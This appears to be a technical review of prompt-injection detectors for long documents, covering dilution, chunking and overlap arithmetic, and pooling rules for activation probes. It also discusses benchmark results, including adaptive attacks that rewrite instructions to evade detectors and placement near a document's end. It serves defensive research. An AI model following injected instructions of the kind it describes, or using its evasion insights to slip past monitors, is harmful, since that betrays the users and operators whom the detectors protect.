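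One difference is that Zou and colleagues inserted the instruction three times at random positions in each long document to simulate a stronger attack. Repetition may well make the attack more effective against the model, but it also gives the detector three chances to detect the instruction. If each copy had an independent 27% chance of being missed, all three would be missed only about 2% of the time. The copies are not independent, because PIShield computes one probability for the whole document, but the calculation shows that a low miss rate with three copies is compatible with a much higher one with a single copy.

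By the same calculation, repetition seems to be only part of the explanation. With three independent copies, the miss rate on papers would fall from 34% to about 4%, close to the result Zou and colleagues reported, but the miss rate on emails would fall only from 85% to about 61%.

The training data probably explains some of the rest. Half of PIShield's 20,000 training examples came from Wikipedia text of 100 to 10,000 words, with an instruction at a random position in the attacked ones. One of the two long test sets also consists of Wikipedia paragraphs, of up to 10,000 words, with instructions at random positions. LongPIBench contains papers, résumés, code and email threads, which are quite different from most of this training data.

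The wording of the attacks also differed. The PIShield tests used an explicit instruction to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, similar in form to the instructions in the training data. The authority message in LongPIBench mixes its commands with praise and statements about awards, which resemble ordinary prose.

Nobody has published a test that changes these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The most useful next experiment would be to run PIShield on its own test documents with one copy of the instruction instead of three. PIShield's good results on long Wikipedia text suggest that a probe can handle long documents when its training includes long examples.

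A larger model does not necessarily help. When Zou and colleagues built the probe on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its miss rate on long stories rose from 2% to 15%. That set had 100 attacked documents, so the increase is probably not due to chance.

### Adding text to the same document

The best way to isolate the effect of length is to keep the attack and the task fixed and change only the amount of surrounding text. No one has done this for the detectors in the tables above, but three studies have done something similar for other defences or for harmful text.

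Liu and colleagues varied how much of a paper the model received, with and without defences. Without a defence, length made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). With MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama fine-tuned to ignore instructions in data, the ASR rose from 0% with the abstract to 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. With PromptLocate, which finds and removes suspicious text, it rose from 13% to 19% and then to 45%.

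The figures for the full paper seem to have been replaced by the averages over the four LongPIBench tasks, since the two sets are identical for all seven conditions. The benchmark's other results give an ASR on paper review alone of 100% for MetaSecAlign and 56% for PromptLocate. If the figures were replaced, the true increases were even larger, and the conclusion that these defences weaken with length still holds.

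The experiment does not show why the defenses weaken. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is dilution, and the other is that the user's instruction and the injected one change position relative to the rest of the text. MetaSecAlign's failure is only indirect evidence about detection, because its task is to resist the injected instruction, not report it.

In November 2026, Phan, Pham and Nguyen published a larger matched comparison, LC-Inj-SQuAD, in *MINE*. They started with questions about short passages, typically 100 to 300 words long, and kept the sentence containing the answer. They then used GPT-5.4-mini to expand the text before and after that sentence, staying on the same topic without revealing the answer. This produced 694 pairs of short and long contexts, and the long ones average 4,032 words.

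They tested five types of fixed attack against three models. The table gives the average ASR on the short and then the long contexts:

| Defence | Llama 3B | Llama 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
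| Marking the data with delimiters | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Repeating the user's question after the data | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MELON | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

RAGDefender groups passages by similarity and removes those that look out of place. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden and flags a possible attack if the model behaves the same way.

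Phan and colleagues conclude that existing defences lose accuracy or security as the context grows, but their results support a narrower claim. Three defences became much weaker on long contexts, but only with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Repeating the user's question after the data worked slightly better on long contexts with all three models, perhaps because the question then stays close to the point where the model begins its answer. The attack success rate against MELON also fell, but MELON answered too few of the users' questions correctly to be of much use at either length. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it answered 30% correctly on short contexts and 23% on long ones.

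The filter from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, which Phan and colleagues call INDIRECT-PIA, was trained on labelled attacks. It stopped every attack tested on both short and long contexts, but sometimes left the models answering too few questions correctly. Against four of the five attack types, they still answered 65% to 89% correctly on short contexts and 66% to 87% on long ones.

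The fifth type, a conversational attack, moves gradually from the topic of the document to the injected instruction. Against this attack, the models with INDIRECT-PIA answered 4% to 18% of the questions correctly on short contexts and 20% to 26% on long ones. The filter probably removed the answer along with the attack, but it would have looked perfect if only the ASR had been reported. Length did not cause the loss, because accuracy was lower on the short contexts.

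One weakness of the matched design is that the long contexts differ from the short ones in authorship as well as length, because GPT-5.4-mini wrote most of the added text. Phan and colleagues also measured attack success rate and answer accuracy rather than false positive and false negative rates, so their comparison supports conclusions about whole systems more than about detectors.

### Harmful sentences among harmless ones

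The cleanest test of dilution used offensive text rather than injected instructions. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (October 2025), Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless social media posts and comments into numbered lists and asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name the harmful ones. They fixed the number of harmful sentences at between 10 and 100, then added harmless ones until the list contained up to 200 sentences.

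As the list grew, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged were harmful. The second decline is partly due to the lower base rate of harmful sentences, so some of it would occur even if the models judged each sentence as well as before.

The base rate can't explain the first decline, because the number of harmful sentences stayed the same and only the harmless text around them increased. This is direct evidence that dilution can reduce recall, at least in these models.

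The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful nevertheless stayed fairly close to the truth, though the models seemed to reach them without identifying the right sentences. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead showed the models one sentence at a time, the models missed fewer harmful sentences but raised more false alarms. Llama, for example, found 89% of the hate speech in one dataset but called 71% of all the sentences hateful, when only 38% were.

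These results probably understate the difficulty of finding one injected instruction. Even in the most diluted lists, 5% of the sentences were harmful, a far larger share than a two-sentence instruction would make up in a long paper. The models also found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse, which suggests that an instruction in a polite, official tone would be harder to find than one with stock phrases. However, a command addressed to an AI model may stand out more in a coherent document than an insult does in these lists of unrelated sentences.

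### Where the instruction appears

An attacker can choose where to put the instruction, and the choice affects both the model and the detector. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended Llama model:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

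The attack success rate was lowest when the malicious instruction was at the front on three of the four tasks, and the difference was largest for code. These experiments did not measure how position affected the detectors. In the lists of social media posts, however, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better in the middle.

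If the same pattern holds for injected instructions, placing one near the end of a document would make the model more likely to follow it and the detector more likely to miss it. A classifier that reads only the start of a document would also give attackers a reason to write near the end. A test that places every instruction in the first paragraph would therefore overestimate how well a detector works in practice.

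### Adaptive attacks and newer models

All the detector results on long documents described so far come from fixed attacks. A real attacker can rewrite an instruction after seeing it fail. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that automates this process. A language model first rewrites the instruction in ten different styles, such as an author's note or a system update. It then makes the wording subtler if a defence detects the attack, or more forceful if the target model ignores the instruction.

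The platform includes the six LongBench sets that PISanitizer used, with injected tasks that suit each document, such as adding a phishing link, promoting a product or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired. Geng and colleagues ran DataSentinel, PromptGuard, Attention Tracker and PIGuard at their default settings, alongside several defences that try to prevent or remove attacks. Across the whole platform, defences that worked on some tasks failed on others, and the rewritten attacks got past many of them.

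If a user asks a question about a document, an attacker can insert a false answer into the document as a statement of fact. The inserted text is ordinary disinformation and contains no instruction, so a detector that searches for instructions has nothing to find, whatever threshold it uses.

PIShield was not among the defences in that comparison. Zou and colleagues tested it themselves against an attacker who knew the probe's weights and adjusted the instruction to evade it while still controlling the model. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks. The attacks were all in short texts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well PIShield would detect an attacker who can also hide the instruction among thousands of benign tokens.

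Newer models follow crude instructions in long documents much less often than older ones. In the PISanitizer tests, the attack with stock phrases succeeded against the small Llama model 92% of the time on questions about research papers and 97% of the time on summaries of government reports. Against GPT-5, it succeeded 13% of the time on the questions and 0% on the summaries. Code completion was the exception, where the attack succeeded against GPT-5 68% of the time.

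More carefully written attacks still work against newer models. In *PIArena*, Geng and colleagues report high attack success rates against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The more recent GPT-5.6 was also vulnerable to the authority message in LongPIBench. An operator therefore can't rely on a newer model to resist the attacks that a detector misses, particularly when the attacker has tailored the instruction to the document.

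## Splitting the document and scoring each part

Many detectors can't process a long document in one pass. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for the newer PromptGuard, gives a window of 512 tokens, or about 380 words, and recommends splitting longer inputs and scanning the parts in parallel. The detector scores each part, called a chunk, on its own. Of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, ten have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and four have 2,048, which is about a fifth of a 10,000-token paper.

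Commercial services accept more text. Google Cloud says its screening service, Model Armor, checks up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts up to 10,000 characters per call, about 2,500 tokens of English.

These products behave differently when a document exceeds the limit. Following the developers' documentation, Liu truncated long inputs for eleven of the fifteen detectors and split them for the other four. A truncating detector still returns a score, without indicating that it covers only the beginning of the document. Microsoft's service returns an error. If Model Armor finds no match in a text that is too long, it reports that it skipped the check. An application that looks only for a positive match would let that document through. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that avoids the problem by splitting long text and sending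 each part to Microsoft's service in a separate call. Its time limit applies to each call, so checking a long document can take much longer than the setting suggests.

A detector with a larger window can process a long document whole, but the benign text still dilutes the instruction. A 30-token instruction makes up 0.05% of a text that fills Model Armor's window, but 6% of a 512-token chunk and 23% of a 128-token chunk. This larger share is the second reason to split a document, even when it fits in the window.

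### Where to cut

The simplest method is to cut the document every *K* tokens. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) calls this *Fixed Token Chunking*. The detector processes each token exactly once, but a boundary can split an instruction. For an instruction of *m* tokens at a random position, the probability of a split is about (*m* − 1)/*K*. With 512-token chunks, that is 6% for a 30-token instruction and 33% for a 170-token one, roughly the length of the authority message in LongPIBench. With 128-token chunks, the probability for the 30-token instruction rises to about 23%. If only one boundary splits the instruction, one piece still contains at least half of it, so the detector may still catch it.

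Overlapping windows avoid such cuts by repeating some text from one chunk in the next. They also don't depend on punctuation. *ChunkRank* (2026), a system for splitting documents, uses token windows by default because they need no sentence detection and so work in any language. This should also help with source code and tables, which often have no sentences.

Splitting at sentences gives the instruction the largest share of the chunk that contains it. But according to *PromptLocate* (2025), a sentence can contain both injected and clean text, while single words give a detector too little context. PromptLocate therefore uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, to divide sentences into coherent pieces. Sentence splitting also produces many chunks, such as 400 for a 10,000-token paper with 25 tokens per sentence.

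A detector that works well on whole documents may work less well on single sentences. In their study of detection and removal, Chen and colleagues trained two detectors on whole documents, then used them to classify individual sentences. DeBERTa was more accurate on documents, averaging 99.1% compared with 97.2% for Qwen2-1.5B. But when the researchers deleted every sentence that a detector flagged, DeBERTa removed an average of 94% of the injected instructions and Qwen removed 97%. DeBERTa removed every instruction that came with a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, but only 80% to 99% of the others. It seems to have depended more on that phrase when it classified sentences without the rest of the document.

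Documents often have natural divisions, such as the messages in an email thread or the comments below an article. *PromptLocate* suggests treating each review or comment on a page as one segment. This keeps each person's words together and separate from everyone else's, which suits an attack that a stranger has posted among legitimate comments. Some units will exceed the detector's window, so a reasonable approach is to split at the natural divisions first and then use overlapping windows inside any unit that is too long.

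### How much overlap is enough

Suppose each window is *w* tokens long and a new window starts every *s* tokens. Any instruction of up to *w* − *s* + 1 tokens then fits entirely inside at least one window, provided the last window reaches the end of the document. This is because some window starts at most *s* − 1 tokens before the instruction, which leaves at least *w* − (*s* − 1) tokens of that window for the instruction.

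Smaller steps protect longer instructions but require more windows. For a 10,000-token document and a 512-token window, the figures are:

| Step | Overlap | Longest instruction certain to be whole | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 1 token | 20 |
| 384 | 128 | 129 tokens | 26 |
| 256 | 256 | 257 tokens | 39 |
| 128 | 384 | 385 tokens | 76 |

Overlap multiplies the number of windows by about *w*/*s*, so halving the step roughly doubles the computation. Keeping a short instruction whole within at least one window adds very little. For 30 tokens, a step of 483 is small enough, and the document needs 21 windows instead of 20. The 170-token authority message needs a step of 343 or less, which takes at least 29 windows. Overlap adds proportionally more computation when the windows are small. With 128-token windows, keeping a 30-token instruction whole raises the number of windows from 79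 to 101.

The rule guarantees only that some window contains the whole instruction. The instruction may still lie at the edge of that window, with no surrounding text on one side. To get 50 tokens of context on each side, a designer can add 100 to the instruction length before calculating the step.

The word "stride" can cause mistakes because some software uses it for the step between windows and some for the overlap. Liu ran a detector called Sheltron with windows of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 768. At least one window is guaranteed to contain the whole instruction if it is no longer than 257 tokens when 768 is the step, or 769 tokens when 768 is the overlap.

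### The cost of flagging a document for one chunk

The usual rule flags a document if the detector flags any of its chunks. If the detector flags a clean chunk with probability *p*, and errors on different chunks are independent, it passes all *n* chunks of a clean document with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The false positive rate for *n*-chunk documents is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 10,000-token document has 40 chunks of 256 tokens. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, it flags 33% of clean documents of that length. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean chunks, it flags 3.9% of those documents. To keep the document false positive rate at 1%, it has to flag only about 0.025% of clean chunks, or one in 4,000. At that setting, it would still flag about 5% of clean documents with 200 chunks.

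A 40-chunk document requires a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.025% per chunk, which is hard to reach without losing recall. The PromptShield detector lost half its recall when the allowed FPR fell from 1% to 0.05%, which is still twice the required rate. Verifying a rate of 0.025% takes about 40,000 clean chunks if the evaluator wants to see even ten false alarms.

Liu's tests on general text give an idea of real chunk rates. The data consisted of 7,504 harmless passages of 80 to 220 words from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages, which makes them about the size of a chunk. The last column applies the formula to 40 such passages:

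| Detector | Clean passages flagged | Expected share of clean 40-chunk documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 11% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 36% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 72% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 91% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 98% |

Horizon-Labs had the best recall on both of Liu's agent benchmarks and flagged almost no clean tool outputs, but at its default threshold it might flag a third of clean long documents. The estimated rate for Prompt Guard 2 is much lower, but it conflicts with LongPIBench, where Prompt Guard 2 flagged a large share of the clean documents. The type of text or the handling of long inputs may explain the difference. A detector that rarely flags clean short passages still needs to be tested on complete documents.

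The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors within one document usually aren't. If a detector wrongly flags one paragraph of an article about prompt injection, it will probably flag others. For a given *p*, this clustering lowers the share of documents with at least one false alarm. With 40 chunks and a *p* of 1%, that share can range from 1%, if the detector flags either every chunk of a document or none, to 40%, if no document has more than one false alarm.

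Suppose that 95% of documents are ordinary, with a chunk rate of 0.1%, and 5% are security manuals, with a chunk rate of 18%. The average chunk rate is still about 1%, but the detector flags only about 9% of documents instead of 33%, including nearly every security manual. This clustering would help a company that handles mostly ordinary documents, but a security company would find the detector unusable.

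Liu's agent tests show the same effect with real data. One flagged output can stop a task, so a task is comparable to a document and an output to a chunk. The 97 AgentDojo tasks had 339 clean outputs, an average of 3.5 each. PIGuard, Prompt Guard 1 and ProtectAI's second detector flagged similar shares of these outputs, between 29.5% and 31.9%. If errors were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, each detector would have stopped 70% to 74% of the tasks. ProtectAI's detector stopped 69%, PIGuard 60% and Prompt Guard 1 54%. Part of the gap arises because some tasks have more outputs than others, but that affects all three detectors equally, so the differences between them must come mostly from how their errors cluster. The chunk rate alone doesn't determine the document rate, so an operator has to measure the document rate directly.

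Overlapping windows are strongly correlated because they share text. A sentence that causes a false alarm in one window will often cause another in the next, so 39 overlapping windows should produce fewer flagged documents than 39 separate chunks with the same *p*.

Cleaning the text before splitting it can lower both *p* and *n*. When Liu removed markup such as tables, badges and links from software documentation, the false positive rate on those passages fell from 24.6% to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for ProtectAI's second detector. The operator should remove only text that the protected model won't receive either, because otherwise the model could receive an instruction that the detector had no chance to catch.

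### Smaller chunks in LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues tested splitting on the long documents in LongPIBench. They divided each document into segments of a fixed number of tokens, ran the detector on each segment and flagged the document if the detector flagged any segment. For most detectors, smaller segments lowered the false negative rate but substantially raised the false positive rate. No detector balanced the two rates well at any segment size.

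Smaller chunks may have made the instruction easier to recognize, but false alarms alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a detector recognizes 60% of the chunks that contain an instruction, whatever their size, and flags 1% of clean chunks. If the document has 10 chunks, one of which contains the instruction, the detector flags the document 63% of the time. If it has 40 chunks, the figure rises to 73%, because there are 30 more clean chunks that could trigger a false alarm. The FNR falls from 37% to 27% even though the detector is no better at recognizing instructions. Checking whether the flagged chunk is the one with the instruction can separate the two effects.

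Liu and colleagues report no results with thresholds retuned for each segment size. A threshold that suits one decision per document is too loose for 40, so false alarms should rise. The instruction makes up a larger share of a smaller segment, so that segment might still score above a much stricter threshold. An evaluator could test this by choosing, for each segment size, the threshold that gives a document FPR of 1% on one set of clean documents, and then measuring recall on another set. PIShield would be a good detector to test because it flagged none of the clean generated documents when it processed them without this splitting. Retuning is less likely to help the DeBERTa classifier, which missed most attacks even in short texts.

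The test also doesn't appear to have used overlapping segments. Segments shorter than about 170 tokens would always have split the attack, which was the long authority message, and somewhat longer ones often would have. Overlap might therefore have reduced the misses at small sizes, but it would have meant more segments and probably more false alarms.

LongPIBench also did not test detectors trained specifically for its segments. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues trained their text detector on a section of each page around the injection, paired with the same section of the clean copy. The training objective rewarded the detector for classifying both correctly and for scoring the attacked version higher. The LongPIBench results show that splitting alone does not fix existing detectors at the settings tested, but not how well a detector trained and tuned for segments would work.

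### What a chunk leaves out

A chunk can contain the whole instruction but not the context needed to judge it. "Give this paper a score of 8 or 9" is an attack inside a submitted paper but an ordinary example in a guide for reviewers. A security article may introduce an example attack in one chunk and quote it in the next, where it looks real. In a long email, the greeting that shows whom the writer is addressing may come several chunks before the request. An instruction can also be spread over several chunks that each look harmless.

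*WebSentinel* (2026), a detector for agents that browse the web, keeps some of this context. It treats pop-up text as suspicious if the text doesn't fit the purpose of the page, which a detector can't judge from the pop-up alone. Supplying the full page would bring back the length problem, since a Reddit thread can have hundreds of comments. WebSentinel therefore removes material that is unlikely to help. To judge a pop-up on Reddit, for example, it discards the comments and keeps the main post.

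Whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on the user's task, which the document doesn't contain. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that receives this task. After the agent proposes an action or an answer, the detector uses a language model's attention weights to find the text that most influenced that output. To avoid cutting an instruction at a fixed boundary, it slides a small window over the document, selects the places with the most attention and keeps the text around them. A second language model then receives these passages, the user's task, the agent's output and a list of rules. One possible rule treats instructions in Alice's email as benign if the user asked the agent to read that email.

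On six sets of long documents from LongBench, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate to 6% or less, compared with 11% to 86% for PromptGuard, and had almost no effect on answer quality when there was no attack. The result can't be attributed to the added context alone, because AgentWatcher also selects passages differently and uses a language model trained on 20,000 examples to judge them. The method avoids scoring every chunk, but a language model still has to process the whole document once to produce the attention weights.

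Giving an existing detector the user's request can make it less accurate. Sheltron has an input field for the user's goal, though its documentation doesn't describe using the field this way. When Liu put the request there, recall at a 1% FPR fell from 20% to 9% on AgentDojo and from 95% to 65% on the other agent benchmark, τ-bench. At the default threshold, the FPR on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4% to 70%. Liu suggests that the detector may not have been trained on such input.

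Sheltron also accepts a label for the source of the text. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of "other", reduced the false positive rate from 86% to 4%. A designer who splits a document should therefore label every chunk with its source if the detector's training included such labels.

General-purpose language models can use the user's request without special training. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the request and one tool output at a time. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs, which is far smaller and did not receive the request, did better on both, so a detector can recognize many explicit attacks without it. Liu did not run the two models without the request, so we don't know how much it helped them. The request probably matters more for attacks that resemble legitimate instructions,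 such as the authority message.

Context also takes up space in each window. If a title, a sender and the user's request fill 100 tokens of a 512-token window, only 412 remain for the document, and a 10,000-token paper needs 25 chunks instead of 20 even without overlap. The attacker may also have written some of that context, such as a document's title or an email's subject line. The system should take the user's request and the source label from its own records, and treat everything copied from the document as text that the detector still has to check.

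## Combining many scores into one decision

A detector that flags a document when any chunk crosses the threshold is using the highest chunk score as the document's score. It could instead average all the scores, average only the highest few, or give some more weight than others. Researchers call combining the scores "pooling", and the choice of rule affects whether a detector misses more attacks or raises more false alarms as documents get longer.

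The rules work on chunk scores, but most of the evidence comes from activation probes, which can score every token separately.

### How an activation probe scores a token

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. These are the internal states that an activation probe reads. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives token *j* the score

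*s(j)* = *v* · *x(j)* + *b*

where *x(j)* is the token's activation at one chosen layer. Training on labelled examples sets the weights *v* and the constant *b* and leaves the language model unchanged. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so 0 is the usual default threshold.

Designs differ in which activations they use. Kramár and colleagues take them from a middle layer of the model and pass each one through a small neural network before scoring it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that the outputs of individual components within each layer worked better than the running total that most probes use.

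Probes need little extra computation because the language model already computes the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes performed as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. Only the model's developer, or a team that runs an open model itself, can read the activations and so use a probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products.

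A token's activation can also carry information from all the text before it, so a probe may be able to connect a request with a greeting several pages earlier. A detector that scores chunks separately can't do this. However, the activation can't carry information from later text. If a security article quotes an attack and only then explains that it is an example, the activations for the quotation won't reflect the explanation.

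### The pooling rules

Suppose that a document has *n* tokens with scores *s(1)* to *s(n)*. These are the main ways to turn them into one document score:

| Rule | Document score |
|---|---|
| Mean | [*s(1)* + … + *s(n)*] / *n* |
| Maximum | the highest *s(j)* |
| Top-*k* mean | the sum of the *k* highest scores, divided by *k* |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the highest *e(j)*, where *e(0)* = 0 and *e(j)* = α *s(j)* + (1 − α) *e(j − 1)* |
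| Attention pooling | *a(1) s(1)* + … + *a(n) s(n)*, where *a(j)* = exp *g(j)* / [exp *g(1)* + … + exp *g(n)*] |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest value, over all positions *t*, of [*s(t − w + 1)* + … + *s(t)*] / *w* |
| MultiMax | *m(1)* + … + *m(H)*, where *m(h)* is the highest score that any token receives from head *h* |

The EMA rule keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most. With α at 0.5, the current token supplies half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, developed the rule to counter dilution when detecting requests for help with biological weapons. They trained the probe with the mean and used the EMA only at inference. The mean did worse than the smallest language model they tested as a classifier, while the EMA performed between two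 models that needed about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

Attention pooling is a weighted average. The probe learns a second weight vector, *q*, and computes a logit, *g(j)* = *q* · *x(j)*, for each token. The formula in the table turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. A pair of *q* and *v* is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds their results. McKenzie and colleagues also tested a simpler version, softmax pooling, in which the tokens' own scores determine the weights.

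McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means for probes. A window of *w* tokens slides along the document one token at a time, and the document's score is the highest average token score in any window. MultiMax, from Kramár and colleagues, uses several heads that each score every token differently. The document's score is the sum of the heads' highest scores.

### Thirty malicious tokens in a growing document

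Suppose each of the 30 tokens in an injected instruction scores +10 and every benign token scores −1. In a 100-token document, the mean score is (30 × 10 − 70) / 100 = 2.3, which is above the default threshold of 0. In a 1,000-token document, it is (300 − 970) / 1,000 = −0.67, so the detector misses the attack. The mean falls below 0 once the document is longer than 330 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

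Attention pooling gives the instruction more weight, but benign text still dilutes it. Suppose that the malicious tokens have logits 5 higher than the rest. Each then has a weight about 148 times that of a benign token, because exp 5 is about 148. This table shows the results for different lengths:

| Document length | Mean | Attention weight on the instruction | Attention score | Maximum | Highest token in a clean document |
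|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 98% | 9.8 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.67 | 82% | 8.0 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | −0.97 | 31% | 2.4 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.4% | −0.95 | 10 | 13.6 |

Attention pooling works well up to 10,000 tokens in this example but fails at a million, because the benign tokens together outweigh the 30 malicious ones even though each has very little weight. For the instruction to keep half the total weight, its logits would have to be 5.8 higher than the rest at 10,000 tokens and 10.4 higher at a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 2.3 to the required difference, so a probe might learn a large enough difference if its training included long documents.

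Benign text doesn't dilute the maximum, but longer documents produce more false alarms. The last column of the table assumes that benign scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of *n* such scores tends to rise with *n*, because a longer document has more chances of containing an unusually high one. With a threshold of 10, a detector would flag about 1% of clean documents of 100 tokens, 12% of those of 1,000, 71% of those of 10,000 and nearly all of those of a million. The same effect occurs with chunks, but a document contains far more tokens than chunks.

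The scores of the malicious tokens also vary. With the same standard deviation, the highest of the 30 would average about 16, above the 13.6 for a clean document of a million tokens. The maximum could therefore still separate most attacked documents from clean ones, but only with a threshold suited to their length. A threshold chosen on short documents would be far too low for long ones.

A top-*k* mean averages only the *k* highest token scores, so it divides by *k* instead of the document's length. If *k* is 30, the score is 10 at every length. If *k* is 100, the score is 2.3 for any document of at least 100 tokens, because the average always includes 70 benign tokens. But the *k* tokens can come from anywhere in the document, so scattered high scores in a long clean document can trigger a false alarm.

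With α at 0.5, the EMA smooths only about as much as a three-token average, so it behaves much like the maximum. Starting from −1, it reaches 9.3 after four malicious tokens, so it would catch even a very short instruction. But a single benign token that scores +10 raises it to 4.5, well above the threshold.

MultiMax with one head is simply the maximum. With more heads, each head's maximum tends to rise with length, and the increases add up.

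### Choosing the length of the window

Averaging scores over a window of tokens makes it less likely that one accidentally high score will flag a whole text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) averages over 16 tokens during training for this reason. If a benign token scores +10 and its neighbours each score −1, the average is −0.31 over 16 tokens and −0.63 over 30.

However, a window longer than the instruction also contains benign text. The following table uses the same scores as before for a 10,000-token document. The second column gives the average score of the window with the most malicious tokens, ignoring random variation. The third gives an upper limit on the expected highest window score in a clean document.

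| Window length | Window on the instruction | Highest clean window, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | −0.67 | −0.63 |

The difference is largest when the window is as long as the instruction. A shorter window leaves more random variation in the average, and a longer one averages in benign text. At 1,000 tokens, the expected difference is almost zero.

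The designer doesn't know how long the instruction will be, and an attacker can make it shorter. In this example, a window that is too short does less harm than one that is too long. Shortening the window from 30 tokens to 10 reduces the difference from 8.9 to 7.3, while lengthening it to 100 reduces the difference to 2.1. Published probes use windows of 10, 16 or 40 tokens, or roughly 8 to 30 words.

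The calculation assumes that high scores in benign text are scattered at random. A security article that quotes an attack produces a long run of high scores, and averaging over a short window doesn't lower them. Window averaging therefore reduces false alarms from random variation but not from hard negatives like this one.

### Gemini probes on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on very long inputs in January 2026. Their probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. For each probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on separate short prompts, which they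 also used to set its threshold.

The clean prompts in the long test were ordinary coding requests with public code repositories added before or after them until the prompts were nearly as long as Gemini could accept. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacked prompts were built in a similar way, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Only one probe was trained on data that included long prompts.

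| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling windows with attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
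| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The mean and attention probes worked reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks. The EMA and MultiMax probes caught nearly all of them but flagged many more clean prompts. Both results match the worked example, in which averages over the whole document fall toward the benign score and maxima rise.

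In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of attacks. The paper's text contradicts this, saying that the probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it raises too many false alarms. The results are more reliable, especially since the paper also describes MultiMax as a way to prevent dilution, which causes misses.

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with rolling windows for further experiments. It has 10 heads and computes an attention-weighted average in each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest average. The weights are rescaled inside each window, so text outside a window can't reduce the weight on an instruction inside it. After training only on short prompts, the probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of clean long prompts. In repeated simulations of choosing the best training run, it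 had a lower weighted error than the attention and MultiMax probes more than 99% of the time.

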